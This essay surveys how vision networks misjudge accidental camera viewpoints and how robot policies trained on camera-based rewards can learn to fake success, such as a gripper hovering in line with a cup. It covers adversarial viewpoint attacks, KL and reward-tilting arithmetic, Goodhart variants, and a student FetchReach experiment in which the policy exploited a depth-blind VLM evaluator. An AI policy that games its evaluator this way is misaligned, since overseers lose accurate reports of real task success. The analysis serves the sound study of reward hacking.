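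The team used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects. The best of 40 standard classifiers scored 29% on it. Early vision-language models, which connect images with text, did better. The strongest, BLIP-2, scored 84% on general views of the same objects and 58% on ImageNet-V+. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The benchmark also has the same bias as the search that produced it, so a model could score 100% and still be fooled by a hovering gripper.

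### Small steps among familiar views

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks fail only on unusual views by training them on half a million rendered images of objects from 11 categories. They drew the camera and lighting settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so no view within those ranges was rarer than another.

The networks still made many errors. A ResNet-18 network, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, correctly classified 75% of new images of the objects it had trained on. The errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions, and upside-down objects were not especially difficult. The team then looked for errors near correctly classified images with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly tries variations and builds on the most promising. Changing the camera settings produced an error in 71% of cases,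 with an average change of 1.8% of their range. Changing the lights instead produced an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.5%.

A network that errs on a quarter of all images will have errors close to many of its correct answers, which makes the search's high success rate less surprising. The comparison between networks supports this. The most accurate network, at 82%, was also the hardest to fool, with the search succeeding in 45% of cases. The three transformer networks were 58% to 64% accurate, and the search fooled them about 85% of the time.

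Madan and colleagues argue that the errors arise because, in data with many dimensions, most examples lie near a boundary between categories, and the network places that boundary slightly wrong. They showed this for simple artificial data but could not for the rendered objects, where the true boundary is hard to define.

These errors resemble accidental views in that a small camera movement separates a right answer from a wrong one. But the experiment didn't measure how far the camera could keep moving before the network was right again. An error confined to a narrow range of angles might come from an accidental view, but one that continues for 30 degrees does not. The search also stops as soon as the network errs, whether or not anything in the picture lines up. The study does show that the network remains sensitive to small changes of view even when unusual views are excluded.

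### What happens at accidental viewpoints?

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for accidental viewpoints specifically. They studied nine vision networks that other systems build on, including CLIP. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The team gave every viewpoint v an instability score, the average distance between its features and those of the neighboring viewpoints:

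instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over all neighbors u

This is related to Freeman's derivative but is computed on the network's features instead of the pixels. The main test used 8,200 household objects, each rendered every five degrees around a full circle. The team labeled the 3% of viewpoints with the highest scores as unstable. Because they fixed that share in advance, the study doesn't measure how common accidental viewpoints are, and steps of five degrees are too coarse to detect the narrowest ones.

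An algorithm then sorted the unstable viewpoints into two groups by their features. In the samples the team inspected, one group was mostly accidental views, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on, and the other was mostly unusual views, such as a cushion seen from an uncommon side. When a person labeled 2,000 viewpoints as accidental or not, the networks' groupings matched 78% of the labels on average.

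The networks agreed much more about which views were accidental than about which were unusual. The number of viewpoints that two networks both put in a group, divided by the number that at least one of them put there, averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual ones. This makes sense because whether a painting is edge-on doesn't depend on the network, whereas what counts as unusual depends on each network's training images.

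CLIP's accuracy also fell further on accidental views than on unusual ones. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental views. In a dataset of real videos, the order was the same but the gap was smaller, with CLIP's first guess correct for 79% of stable views, 68% of unusual views and 48% of accidental views. That dataset's accidental group also included views in which something temporarily blocked the object.

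A low score at an accidental viewpoint doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the network, since a person might not recognize a painting from its edge either. It does indicate a flaw if the network gives a definite wrong answer instead of an uncertain one. For example, LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP, described a dresser seen from an accidental viewpoint as a book.

The features still contain some useful information. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features identified 63% of the accidental views. It may have learned, for example, that a thin vertical strip in a furniture catalog is usually a picture frame. Another simple classifier used the features of a single image to tell stable from unstable viewpoints, with 82% to 97% accuracy on the household objects and 72% to 77% on the real videos.

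That seems to contradict Wilkes and colleagues, who showed that a single view can't reveal whether two corners touch or only line up. Both findings can hold, because the geometry is ambiguous but household objects are regular enough that a strip is probably something flat seen from the side. Such regularity helps less when a gripper is in front of a cup, because overlap in the image usually does mean contact.

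### Do current models still make these errors?

Vision-language models have improved a lot since Ruan's tests, and many robot reward models now build on them. Recent studies mostly test vision-language models on prepared images instead of searching for the worst viewpoint. They find that the models still make errors about depth and camera position, though these errors often don't depend on an accidental viewpoint.

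In *Seeing from Another Perspective* (2025), people put several camera viewpoints in the right order 89% of the time, while leading models scored more than 50 percentage points lower. *Ultimate3D* found that both older and more recent model families were poor at recognizing camera-object relations. It also found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised one LLaVA model's accuracy at identifying the camera's viewpoint from 31% to 72%. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found that most models also judge a task's progress less well when the camera changes.

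The evidence most relevant to the hovering gripper concerns depth. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models on which of two objects is closer. Closer objects often look larger and appear lower in the picture, but some scenes were built so that size or vertical position suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy fell sharply on these scenes in all five model families. When vertical position was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7%, both worse than guessing. As the misleading cues grew stronger, the models moved gradually further from the right answer. *CueClash* (2026) likewise concludes that frontier models rely heavily on the 2D layout of the image when judging 3D relations.

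These errors don't require an accidental viewpoint. A model that relies on vertical position to judge depth will be wrong across the wide range of views where that cue and the true depth disagree. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) reports similarly stable errors. When the viewpoint changed, geometry-based methods adjusted their estimates, but vision-language models often gave nearly the same wrong answer. Getting the same answer from several angles therefore doesn't show that the answer is correct.

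*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared ways to correct models misled by perspective, and found that an alternative view was more effective than a depth map. Adding the depth map raised the number of answers that matched the real scene from 25 to 33, but it also raised the number that followed the flat image from 57 to 65. So a model may not use depth information even when it receives it, and an error that seems to come from an accidental viewpoint can be partly an error of interpretation.

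### Errors made to survive a change of view

An attacker can also deliberately make an error hold from many angles. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced a technique called expectation over transformations. As Alcorn's team describes it, they used a 3D renderer to design a surface texture that would make a classifier misidentify an object across a wide range of camera views. The technique changes the object's surface pattern but not its shape or its alignment with everything else.

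The technique optimizes an average. Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024), in *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, use a version that adds one pattern of noise, δ, to rendered images of an object instead of painting its surface. They choose δ to minimize

E[L(f(I(v) + δ), t)]

where I(v) is the image from viewpoint v, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and E averages over viewpoints. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint scores badly because it fails everywhere else.

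Green's team tested their method on 121 objects with ten views of each, using half of the images to create the noise and half to test it. In the simpler version of the attack, any wrong label counts as a success. The classifier gave the correct label an average probability of 51% before the attack. At the lowest noise level, the attack reduced this to nearly zero on the images used to create the noise and to 8% on the test images. A standard attack without the multi-view design reduced it to 26% on the test images.

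An optimizer that has to succeed from many viewpoints stops depending on any one of them, but it can still exploit errors the network makes from all of them. Adding cameras to a robot's evaluator should make accidental alignments less useful, but it won't correct a network that misclassifies a certain texture or posture as success.

### Training against bad viewpoints

Two teams tried to reduce these errors by training networks on the views that fooled them. Alcorn's team did this with their 30 objects. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects it was still 89%. Madan's team, working with artificial data, added 20,000 examples that the network had misclassified to 100,000 training examples, and the search still found errors every time.

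Ruan and colleagues did better with more objects. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), alternates between using GMVFool to search for viewpoints that raise the classifier's loss and training the classifier to lower its loss on images from those viewpoints, mixed with ordinary photographs. The team built 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 categories and used 90% of them for training. To keep the training views varied, VIAT sometimes applies the bad viewpoints found for one object to others in the same category. This works because a view that fools a classifier about one sofa tends to fool it about other sofas.

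Training on viewpoints found by search raised ResNet-50's accuracy against GMVFool from 9% to 60%, and that of ViT-B/16, a transformer network, from 29% to 83%. Training on random viewpoints raised them only to 34% and 67%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

The gains were much smaller on real images. ResNet-50 improved from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, from 38.8% to 39.8% on real videos of chairs, and from 81% to 87% on real videos of cameras. The large gains on ImageNet-V+, where one transformer went from 24% to 79%, should also be read with caution because the benchmark draws on the same collection of 1,000 objects as the training set.

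The team also developed ViewRS, which gives a mathematical guarantee for small changes of view. It doesn't classify a single image. It renders the object from many viewpoints scattered randomly around the starting one, classifies each image and combines the results. If the leading label has probability p, the combined answer stays the same for any change of viewpoint smaller than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

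where σ is the amount of scatter and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With the team's setting of σ = 0.1, a label that wins 90% of the time gets a radius of 0.1 × 1.28, or about 0.13. A radius of 0.1 allows changes of up to roughly 3, 18 and 7 degrees in the three camera angles, though not all at once.

VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 and its certified accuracy from 41% to 77%. For ViT-B/16, it raised the radius from 0.167 to 0.201 and the accuracy from 78% to 94%. Because the guarantee rests on 1,000 sampled viewpoints per object, the team allowed a one-in-1,000 chance that it is wrong. The guarantee applies only to the combined classifier, and the team computed it only around a natural starting view.

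ViewRS handles coincidences much like Freeman's integral, by averaging over viewpoints so that an interpretation that depends on one precise position gets little weight. If a painting looks like a line from one viewpoint, the surrounding viewpoints outweigh that view in the average. But ViewRS needs a 3D reconstruction of the object to render those viewpoints. A robot's evaluator with one fixed camera has only that camera's image, and adding noise to the image doesn't reveal what is behind the gripper.

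### Why a robot is not an attacker

The attacks show that image networks make many errors that an optimizer can find. They don't show that a robot policy would find them, because an attack is optimized to cause errors and a policy is optimized only for reward. A policy can often earn that reward by doing the task, an option ViewFool doesn't have, so whether the policy exploits an error depends partly on whether that is easier to learn than the task.

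Most of these attacks also count any wrong answer as a success, but a policy needs one particular error, a false positive. The closest parallel is an experiment in which Alcorn's team searched for poses that produced a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials for the median pair of object and label, and a search that followed estimated gradients succeeded in 92%. But the team had chosen the 50 wrong labels that came up most often for each object, so these were relatively easy targets.

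A renderer can also place a bus upside down in midair, whereas joint limits, friction and gravity constrain a robot. If the evaluator receives several frames, its input also shows how the gripper reached its final position. A policy therefore has fewer ways to fool its evaluator than an attacker does.

In other respects, the attacks may understate the danger. Dong's team tried to keep the objects recognizable to people, and their method favored broad regions of failure over isolated ones. A policy has neither restriction unless its designers add one. The main attacks also used a single object, usually against a plain background. The hovering gripper requires two things at different depths to line up, so a search around just a bus or a pineapple could not have found it.

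## Why would optimization reach views that chance almost never produces?

Freeman's formula assumes that the scene and the viewpoint are independent. Training a policy against a camera violates this assumption because the algorithm reinforces attempts according to how they look from that camera. Where the gripper stops therefore comes to depend on where the camera is.

Suppose a camera faces a 20-centimeter cube of space, divided into 1,000 cells that are each 2 centimeters wide, with a cup in one of the cells at the back. Ignoring perspective, nine cells lie directly between the camera and the cup. A robot that stops in a random cell reaches the cup in one of 1,000 attempts on average. In another nine, it stops in front of the cup and only seems to touch it. An evaluator that treats overlap in the image as contact therefore misjudges about 0.9% of attempts.

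Now suppose training keeps only the attempts that look successful. The robot then always stops on the viewing axis, where it touches the cup in 10% of attempts and only appears to touch it in the other 90%. Real successes and false positives are both 100 times as common as before. The evaluator's error rate has risen from 0.9% to 90%, although the evaluator hasn't changed.

### What rarity costs

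KL divergence measures, in nats, how far an optimized policy π has moved from the initial policy π₀. It is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the optimized policy's attempts, where π/π₀ is how many times more likely an attempt has become.

Suppose an event has probability p under the initial policy. One way to make it certain is to drop every attempt without it and keep the relative frequencies of the rest. Each remaining attempt becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence from the initial policy is ln(1/p). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no policy that makes the event certain has a smaller divergence.

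Because of the logarithm, even very rare events require only a small shift in the policy. An event with a chance of 1 in 100 requires 4.6 nats, and one with a chance of 1 in a million requires 13.8. The view that makes a wire cube look like a square, at 1 in 27,000, requires 10.2. Luo and colleagues measured how far their robot policies had moved after training against Robometer. From one starting policy, the average was about 2.5 nats per decision, or roughly 185 nats over an attempt with 75 decisions, which is 18 times what the cube's view requires. That total is only an upper limit on how far the mix of outcomes could have shifted, because it includes every change in the robot's movements, most of which may have nothing to do with alignment.

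Even under a tight limit on KL divergence, a policy can make a rare event much more common. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), Russo compares KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each probability. A KL limit of one nat lets a policy raise an event's probability from 1 in 27,000 to about 14%, while a chi-squared limit of one allows only about 0.6%. A KL limit therefore protects much less than a chi-squared limit against behavior the policy almost never showed before.

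### Finding the rare event

A policy may not find the event even if reaching it takes few nats. The simplest way to look for it is to run n attempts and keep the one with the highest score. If only the 1-in-27,000 event scores, 27,000 attempts give a 63% chance of finding it, and 81,000 give a 95% chance. At one minute per attempt, 81,000 attempts would take a robot eight weeks.

Researchers often estimate the KL divergence of this best-of-n method as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 9.2 nats for 27,000 attempts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound. The true divergence can be much lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a case where it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For the all-or-nothing event here, the true divergence is about 5.8 nats.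 The KL divergence required to produce such an event grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of attempts required grows in direct proportion to its rarity.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Russo shows that when the reward is either success or failure, the basic policy gradient equals the gradient from imitating successful attempts, multiplied by the probability of success. When that probability is 1 in 27,000, the policy gradient is tiny. Each of Luo's main training runs used 5,040 attempts, which at the initial rate would have a 17% chance of including the event at least once. An event with a chance of 1 in 100, such as the loose alignment that makes a hovering gripper look like a grasp, would occur about 50 times. If the score is all or nothing, training is therefore much more likely to find loose alignments than exact ones.

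A smooth score removes most of this difficulty. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point minus 0.01 for each pixel between the gripper and the cup in the image. With the camera from the earlier example (a focal length of 400 pixels and a cup one meter away), a gripper 20 centimeters to the side of the cup appears 80 pixels away and scores 0.2. At 10 centimeters it scores 0.6, and on the viewing axis it scores 1. Because every move toward the axis raises the score, the algorithm can approach exact alignment without ever having sampled it.

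The score gives no such guidance about depth. While the gripper is off the axis, moving it away from the camera slightly shrinks the apparent gap, so the score favors greater distance rather than the cup's distance. On the axis, even this effect disappears, and a gripper touching the cup scores the same as one 20 centimeters short of it. The gripper's depth therefore depends on the policy's existing tendencies or on chance.

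Progress grades probably trained policies better than yes-or-no verdicts in Lee's experiments partly because they reward partial improvement. But if a grade improves as the gripper nears the viewing axis, it also makes the false solution easier to learn.

### Which outcomes grow?

To predict what a policy will do, we also need to know how much training favors one outcome over another. A common objective is to maximize

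J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the policy's average reward and β is the price of each nat. A small β makes optimization strong. To find the best policy, define

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Here τ is one complete attempt, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two policies are identical, so the best policy is π_β. Ideal training therefore multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales, which is called exponential tilting.

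Luo's team uses the formula to predict which outcomes become more common. For any class of outcomes c, such as aligned fakes, the growth rate at the start of optimization is

d ln P(c) / d(1/β) = E₀[r | c] − E₀[r]

where E₀ is an average over the initial policy's attempts. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

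Luo and colleagues add that the relevant average covers only the outcomes that the policy can trade for a given outcome. If hovering can replace any failed attempt, it becomes more common as long as it scores above a typical attempt, but if it can replace only real grasps, it has to outscore them. In the first case, fakes can become more common even if the evaluator ranks every real grasp above every fake, because most failures score so badly.

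Shapira and colleagues also show that, for any strength of optimization, the change in an outcome's frequency exactly equals the covariance between that outcome and exp(r/β) under the initial policy, divided by Z. When optimization is strong, an outcome with a low average score can become more frequent instead of less if a few of its instances score very high.

A behavior that depends on precise alignment could easily become rarer under weak optimization and more common under strong optimization. Suppose that 5% of hovering attempts line up exactly and score 1, the other 95% show a visible gap and score 0, and every other kind of attempt scores 0.2. Hovering averages only 0.05, so weak optimization makes it rarer. But once 1/β passes about 2.7, the aligned attempts have multiplied enough to make hovering more common than it was at the start. An engineer who saw hovering decline early in training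 might wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

### Indifference and active selection

The table applies the tilt formula to a hypothetical policy whose attempts are initially 2% real successes, 1% aligned fakes and 97% plain failures. It compares two evaluators. Both give real successes a score of 1 and plain failures a score of 0, but one gives fakes 1 and the other gives them 1.1.

| Optimization strength (1/β) | Fakes score 1: real | Fakes score 1: fake | Fakes score 1.1: real | Fakes score 1.1: fake |
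|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% | 12% | 7% |
| 5 | 55% | 27% | 46% | 38% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 42% | 58% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% | 21% | 79% |

When the evaluator gives fakes and real successes equal scores, training preserves their initial ratio, and fakes never exceed one third of all attempts. When fakes score higher, training increases their share. The real success rate then rises at first but later falls, while the success rate measured by the evaluator climbs to nearly 100%.

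At a strength of 20, the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is 3.5 nats with equal scores and 3.9 nats with unequal ones, but the share of fakes is 33% with equal scores and 79% with unequal ones. Limiting the KL divergence therefore wouldn't reliably prevent this increase in fakes.

In general, the ratio of fakes to real successes equals their initial ratio multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the fakes' advantage in score. Fakes outnumber real successes once gap/β exceeds the logarithm of the initial ratio of successes to fakes. In the table, this happens at a strength of about 7. If the fakes started at 1 in 27,000 instead of 1%, it would happen at about 63. If these rarer fakes had no advantage in score, they would never exceed about 1 in 540 of the apparent successes. A rare view is easy to reach, but the ideal policy increases its share relative to the alternatives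 only if it scores higher than they do.

Real training doesn't always preserve the initial ratio when scores are equal. Dymetman notes that without a KL penalty, any mixture of top-scoring outcomes earns the same reward, even one made entirely of fakes. With a penalty, a neural network may still be unable to represent the ideal mixture, and Dymetman argues that a small β then tends to concentrate the policy on a few high-scoring outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this narrowing to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove. One training run might end with only real grasps and another with only hovering, even though the evaluator scores both equally, so a single failure is weak evidence of active selection.

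A policy can also come to prefer fakes when the evaluator scores each fake the same as a real success. One reason is that fakes can be more reliable. A policy chooses its actions, but friction and chance also affect the outcome, and Russo notes that imitating the actions behind a success can't re-create the luck. Suppose a robot that tries to grasp the cup succeeds 60% of the time, while a robot that hovers always looks successful. Hovering then scores 0.4 higher on average. At a strength of 20, this difference multiplies the odds in favor of hovering by about 3,000.

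Optimization can also favor a fake grasp because it is faster than a real one. Suppose the evaluator gives a reward of 1 as soon as it detects success, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%. A fake that takes 50 steps gets 0.61, while a real grasp that takes 100 steps gets 0.37.

Another common method is to imitate only the attempts that a success detector accepts. Russo proves that if success labels are correct, this method can't make a policy worse. But when 2% of attempts succeed, 1% are fakes, and the detector accepts both, one round of exact imitation yields a policy that fakes a third of the time, provided that the same actions always lead to the same outcome. A stricter threshold can do more harm. If fakes score 1.1 and real successes score below a cutoff of 1.05, only the fakes remain. Russo found a similar problem in an artificial example with 100 options. Raising the threshold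 helped at first but eventually favored options that occasionally scored very high but were worse on average.

### When could this happen to a robot?

Both indifference and active selection require the policy to control the position of the gripper or object relative to the camera. The alignment must also be physically reachable, so an ordinary arm can't exploit an evaluator that only a cup floating in midair could fool. The camera must be fixed or predictable, because if it moved to a new random position for each attempt and the policy couldn't tell where it was, the hovering gripper would look like a grasp only about once in 100 tries. Finally, there must be no independent check, such as a touch sensor, that lowers the score of the fakes.

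If optimization doesn't favor fakes over real successes, fakes cause serious trouble only when they are common to begin with or the policy happens to drift toward them. If optimization does favor fakes, they can start out rare, but their advantage in score, reliability or speed must be large enough to overcome that rarity. The policy also needs either enough attempts to find the alignment by chance or a smooth score that leads toward it.

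A strong enough KL penalty makes both less likely, but it also slows learning of the real task. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL penalties can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the initial policy. Errors in a success probability can't be that large, because it stays between 0 and 1, but smaller errors can also do damage. In the table, fakes take over even though they score only 0.1 more than real successes.

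Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint can become unreliable for an advanced agent when the initial policy is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. A robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations is also a kind of predictor, and if it leaves a little probability on an odd movement, a later policy can adopt that movement with only a modest increase in KL divergence. Cohen's team says current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, although an experiment with a language model suggested the result could matter in practice.

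### What general theory adds

General results about policies trained on imperfect rewards also apply to cameras. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward, or proxy, hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that when every randomized policy is allowed, a proxy is not hackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

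By this definition, any detector that accepts a reachable fake is hackable. A policy that always hovers scores 1 and never succeeds, while one that grasps the cup in 90% of its attempts and visibly fails in the rest scores 0.9, so the detector ranks the worse policy higher. But Skalse's team stresses that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking," because training may never encounter the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

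In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues estimated how often optimization does harm by generating small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. The environments had no cameras and the proxies' errors were random, so the figure doesn't predict how often a visual evaluator would fail, but it shows that an imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline.

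*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward under the initial policy and optimizing it fully gives a worse result than that policy. The evaluator that scores fakes at 1.1 meets both conditions. Its scores initially have a correlation of 0.78 with real success, and the policy that maximizes them never succeeds. At a strength of 20, however, the policy succeeds ten times as often as it did initially. Comparing its success rate before and after training would make the training look worthwhile, even though 79% of its attempts are fakes.

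The same evaluator misjudges only 1% of the initial policy's attempts, but that accuracy isn't enough. Luo's team cites Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the general point that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret after optimization, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result.

Accidental viewpoints also relate to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. The evaluator with equal scores is a simple case, since its errors grow along with real successes. In the extremal variant, selection leads to unusual conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes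 this as optimizing so hard that one leaves "the realm of the typical," much as a policy can leave the range of generic viewpoints.

Causal effects occur when someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal, and adversarial effects involve another agent with its own goals. The hovering gripper fits particularly well with the adversarial case that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. In this case, a designer gives an agent an incentive based on a measure, and the agent raises the measure by changing something the designer assumed was constant or hadn't noticed. Here, that is the gripper's position relative to the viewing axis. The evaluator's designer could ignore this position as long as it varied independently of the camera, but training rewards the policy for controlling it. The policy doesn't need to understand the camera or intend to deceive anyone.

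Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) come closest to the camera problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which studies people who judge a policy from incomplete observations. Each person forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, then judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, the reward model learns these expected values instead of the true ones.

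Suppose a rater knows that two thirds of the initial policy's apparent grasps are real. The rater should then value every apparent grasp at 0.67, which overestimates each fake by 0.67 and underestimates each real grasp by 0.33. Only 1% of the initial policy's attempts are fakes, so the overestimates average 0.0067 per attempt. After training raises that share to one third, they average 0.22.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation" when a policy increases the average overestimate compared with a reference policy and appears to perform at least as well. A policy can meet this definition through indifference alone, even while improving at the real task. They prove that when observations are deterministic, a policy that is optimal under the learned reward but not the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Overjustification means giving up some real performance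 to look better, as a robot might if it wasted time turning the cup toward the camera.

Lang's team also notes that the discrepancy would disappear if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment. It would then use the right P(v | S), the probability of the viewpoint given the scene, and would value an apparent grasp at only 0.21 once 79% of attempts were fakes. A reward model frozen during training can't make this correction, so it keeps scoring an apparent grasp at 0.67 even as such views become weaker evidence of a real one. Lang and colleagues consider perfect knowledge of the policy unrealistic, but even a rough update would move the score in the right direction.

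### Is real success easier to reach?

A robot may still learn to do the task rather than fake it, because doing the task may be easier. Many robot policies start by imitating successful demonstrations, which makes real success much more common than a chance alignment. One of the drawer policies that Luo's team used succeeded in 17% of its attempts before any reinforcement learning. Suppose a grasping policy started at the same rate, and 1 in 100 of its failures happened to look like a success from the camera's position. Fakes would then be about 0.8% of attempts, and an evaluator that scored them the same as real successes would leave them at less than 5% of apparent successes.

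A real grasp can also tolerate more error than a faked one, because closing fingers may pull a slightly misplaced cup into position, while nothing pulls a hovering gripper into line with the camera and the cup. If the fake fools the evaluator only when the gripper is within five millimeters of the right position, and the policy's movements vary by a centimeter, the fake will often fail.

However, hovering requires less precision than touching. Every position where the gripper touches the cup looks right from the camera, but so do many positions in front of the cup. In the 1,000-cell example, the robot has to get three coordinates right to reach the cup and only two to look as if it has. A robot precise enough to touch the cup is therefore precise enough to hover. Demonstrations give the policy examples of real success, but they don't change this geometry.

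The counterargument is weakest for a poorly trained policy that must reach or touch something, because the policy rarely succeeds at first and any point along the viewing axis may look right. It is much stronger for lifting, because a robot that makes the cup rise in the image has already done most of what lifting requires.

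## Has a robot policy been shown to line itself up with the camera?

One experiment has tested this almost directly, and the policy did line itself up with the camera. Three Stanford students ran it in 2025 as their final project for a deep reinforcement learning course. They knew about the 2017 gripper and suspected that a vision-language model would make the same mistake as OpenAI's human raters.

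The task was FetchReach, in which a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a floating red target. An attempt succeeds if the gripper ends within 0.05 units (5 centimeters) of the target. The evaluator was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, which received an image of the scene and output a number. The students trained a policy on those numbers instead of the simulator's reward. Training took about 35 hours.

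Gemma worked well as an evaluator when depth didn't matter. Policies trained on its scores succeeded 93% of the time in a taxi-driving game and 100% of the time in a small maze, both set on a flat grid.

Before training the arm, the students put the gripper and target in various positions and compared Gemma's scores with how close the two really were. When both lay in a plane parallel to the image, the correlation was 0.6. When they lay along the viewing axis, it was −0.2, so the score was useless for judging depth. At random positions it was 0.1.

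Ignoring depth would not fully explain why that last figure is so low. By a rough calculation, a score that measured distance in the image perfectly but ignored depth would still correlate at about 0.8 with true closeness at random positions, because two of the three coordinates are visible. Gemma's scores must have had other errors. A policy can still learn from such scores if the errors tend to average out over many attempts.

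### Where did the gripper stop?

The students tested the trained policy on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final positions fell within a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target, but only 7% of attempts succeeded.

The camera pointed across the scene at 45 degrees to the two horizontal directions, x and y, so moving along the viewing axis changed both by about the same amount. The gripper's final errors in x and y had a correlation of 0.90. If the errors were equally large in x and y, they were about four times as spread out along the diagonal as across it. A policy that controlled the gripper's place in the image but not its depth would produce this pattern.

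The project is coursework, and some of its reported numbers conflict. The success rate is 7% in the results section and conclusion but 0% in the discussion. The students also report a correlation of 0.39 between x and height and one of −0.49 between y and height. These can't both be right if x and y have a correlation of 0.90, because the correlation between y and height would then have to be between −0.05 and 0.75. A misplaced minus sign would explain the conflict and wouldn't affect the main finding.

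### Did a second camera help?

The students then trained a policy with half of the parallel simulations viewed from the side and half from the front. The corridor disappeared, true success rose from 7% to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target.

Each attempt still received its scores from one camera. But a gripper that stops 20 centimeters short on the front camera's viewing axis appears 20 centimeters off to one side in the side camera's image. The two viewing axes cross only at the target, so the gripper looks correctly placed from both cameras only there. Using two cameras works as long as the policy has no information about which one is scoring it. If it did, it might learn a separate false solution for each.

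About 54% of attempts ended between 0.05 and 0.12 units from the target, so most of the remaining failures were near misses. The students had already solved FetchReach with the simulator's true reward, so 41% is a modest result for an easy task. Their remedy, which they describe as randomizing the camera, used only two views, and they warn that it probably won't work in many other environments.

### What else could explain the corridor?

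The project doesn't compare the final positions with those of an untrained policy or a policy trained on the true reward from the same start. Without the first comparison, some of the alignment could in principle have been there before training.

Training probably moved the gripper toward the viewing axis, based on a rough calculation. The standard version of FetchReach places targets at random in a cube 0.3 units wide, centered on the gripper's starting position. If the gripper never moved, it would succeed for about 2% of targets. It would be within 0.05 units of the viewing axis for about 11% of targets, and within 0.1 units for only 39%.

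The corridor passes through the target, so even a perfect policy would end up inside it every time. The evidence of a problem is therefore the spread along the axis. The second comparison, with a policy trained on the true reward, would show whether that spread arises because the arm is harder to control in some directions than in others. The two-camera experiment partly makes up for the lack of this comparison, because it used the same arm and task, and the spread along the axis disappeared when the cameras changed. An even better check would be to turn the single camera by 90 degrees, retrain the policy and see whether the corridor turned with it.

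Luo and colleagues used a stronger design in their study of a different failure. They trained five policies on a learned reward and five on the simulator's true signal, all from the same initial policy, and tested them on the same 512 starting conditions. That let them attribute the difference to the reward. The Stanford students could do only a few runs because each took more than 30 hours. The gap between 7% and 41% is too large to be chance in a test of 100 targets, but luck in training could explain part of it.

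The experiment also covers only one reward model and one task, of a kind that is especially easy to fake from a single camera.

### Did the instructions cause the problem?

The prompt in the project's appendix instructs Gemma to return the "negative distance in pixels" between the gripper and the target. Pixel distance leaves out depth, so even an evaluator that measured it perfectly would give nearly the same score wherever the gripper was along the viewing axis.

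The prompt also has Gemma assume that if the red sphere isn't visible, it must be hidden behind the gripper, and that the gripper is therefore probably close to the target. The reward thus builds in the generic-view inference from overlap to contact.

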